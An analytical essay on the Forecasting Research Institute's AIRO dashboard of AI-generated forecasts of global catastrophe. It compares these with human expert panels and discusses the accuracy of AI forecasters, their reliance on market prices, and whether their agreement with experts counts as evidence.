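The Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard of AI forecasts, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in September. Each week, four leading models separately search the web, read sources, and submit probabilities with short reasons. They don't play personas or discuss their answers. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median.

The table compares AIRO's first published medians with those of LEAP's human experts, for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

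| Catastrophe by | From AI: AIRO | From AI: LEAP experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's forecasts are higher than the experts' throughout, mostly because its forecasts for AI are higher. Subtracting each panel's AI figure from its total for 2050 leaves 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the two panels' forecasts seem to be similar for dangers other than AI.

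The models' forecasts about AI for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%, well above that of Opus 5. All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which limits their variety, and both companies have an interest in how dangerous AI appears.

The Institute chooses the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the set will change as better ones come out. A jump in the forecast could then reflect a change of models instead of new evidence. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would separate the two effects.

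AIRO's conditional forecasts have a similar problem, because each of the four models assumed a score from its own forecast range, and those scores may differ. Risk weights would also need forecasts for each capability. With three capabilities, three harms, and a low and a high level of each capability, a panel would need 18 forecasts, or 36 if each question were asked twice, with the other capabilities held low and then high. A virologist would find that many questions tedious, but a model can answer them every week.

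### How models compare with top forecasters

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark of real-world questions.

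That comparison used superforecasters' answers from 2024, statistically adjusted to bring them up to date. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly, by having both answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

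Some of the models' skill may come from using other people's forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August neither the superforecasters nor any entrant had clearly beaten the market price. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but no market has a comparable record on AI-assisted pandemics.

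de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that the models' main advantage is doing in half an hour research that would take a person a week. They can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. This should help with the number of ransomware attacks, but much less with a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

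Some practices that help win forecasting tournaments would do harm here. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the winning entrants in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament limited how high or low their systems' forecasts could go, because one overconfident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. A floor of 1% barely lowers scores on ordinary questions, but it would make very unequal small risks look equal, just as when an expert rounds them all up to 1%. AIRO evidently has no such floor, since it put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a year at 0.01%, but short-term tournaments can't show whether its models' forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk.

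### Whether agreement with humans is evidence

Models learn from human writing, so they might agree with experts because both are right or because both have absorbed the same opinions. How much the agreement should count depends on how likely it would be if the experts were wrong:

odds that the experts are right, after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong)

Suppose someone gives the experts an even chance of being right, and the model agrees with experts 90% of the time when they are right. If it agrees with them only 30% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement raises their chance of being right to 75%. If it shares their mistakes and agrees 80% of the time when they are wrong, the chance rises only to 53%.

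Lorenz and Fritz used two human cyber studies that came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended, so that the models could not have memorised the experts' answers. The models could still have learned the incident reports and arguments behind those answers. GPT-5.1 may have agreed with group A because it assessed the evidence well, or because group A's argument is more common in writing about AI and hacking.

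Language models may share human experts' mistakes. *Assessing near-term accuracy* found that both groups in the persuasion tournament underestimated AI progress, and a model that had learned to reason like them would have done the same. AIRO's models can also read human forecasts, including LEAP's, when they search the web. Where their forecasts differ from LEAP's, the models aren't just repeating what they read there, but they could still be wrong.

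Predictions of hidden results are better evidence because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Active Site's laboratory trial offers a test much closer to catastrophic risk than benchmark scores. Researchers could ask models how much AI would help the novices, using only models that have no web access and whose training data ended before the results came out. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that asking a newer model to pretend it doesn't know an outcome doesn't work. Human forecasters predicted a 15-point rise in the success rate, which the trial did not find. If the models predicted a similar rise, their agreement with experts on biology would deserve little weight. A prediction near zero would be a reason to take the models seriously where they disagree with the experts, though one trial couldn't establish that they were generally better.
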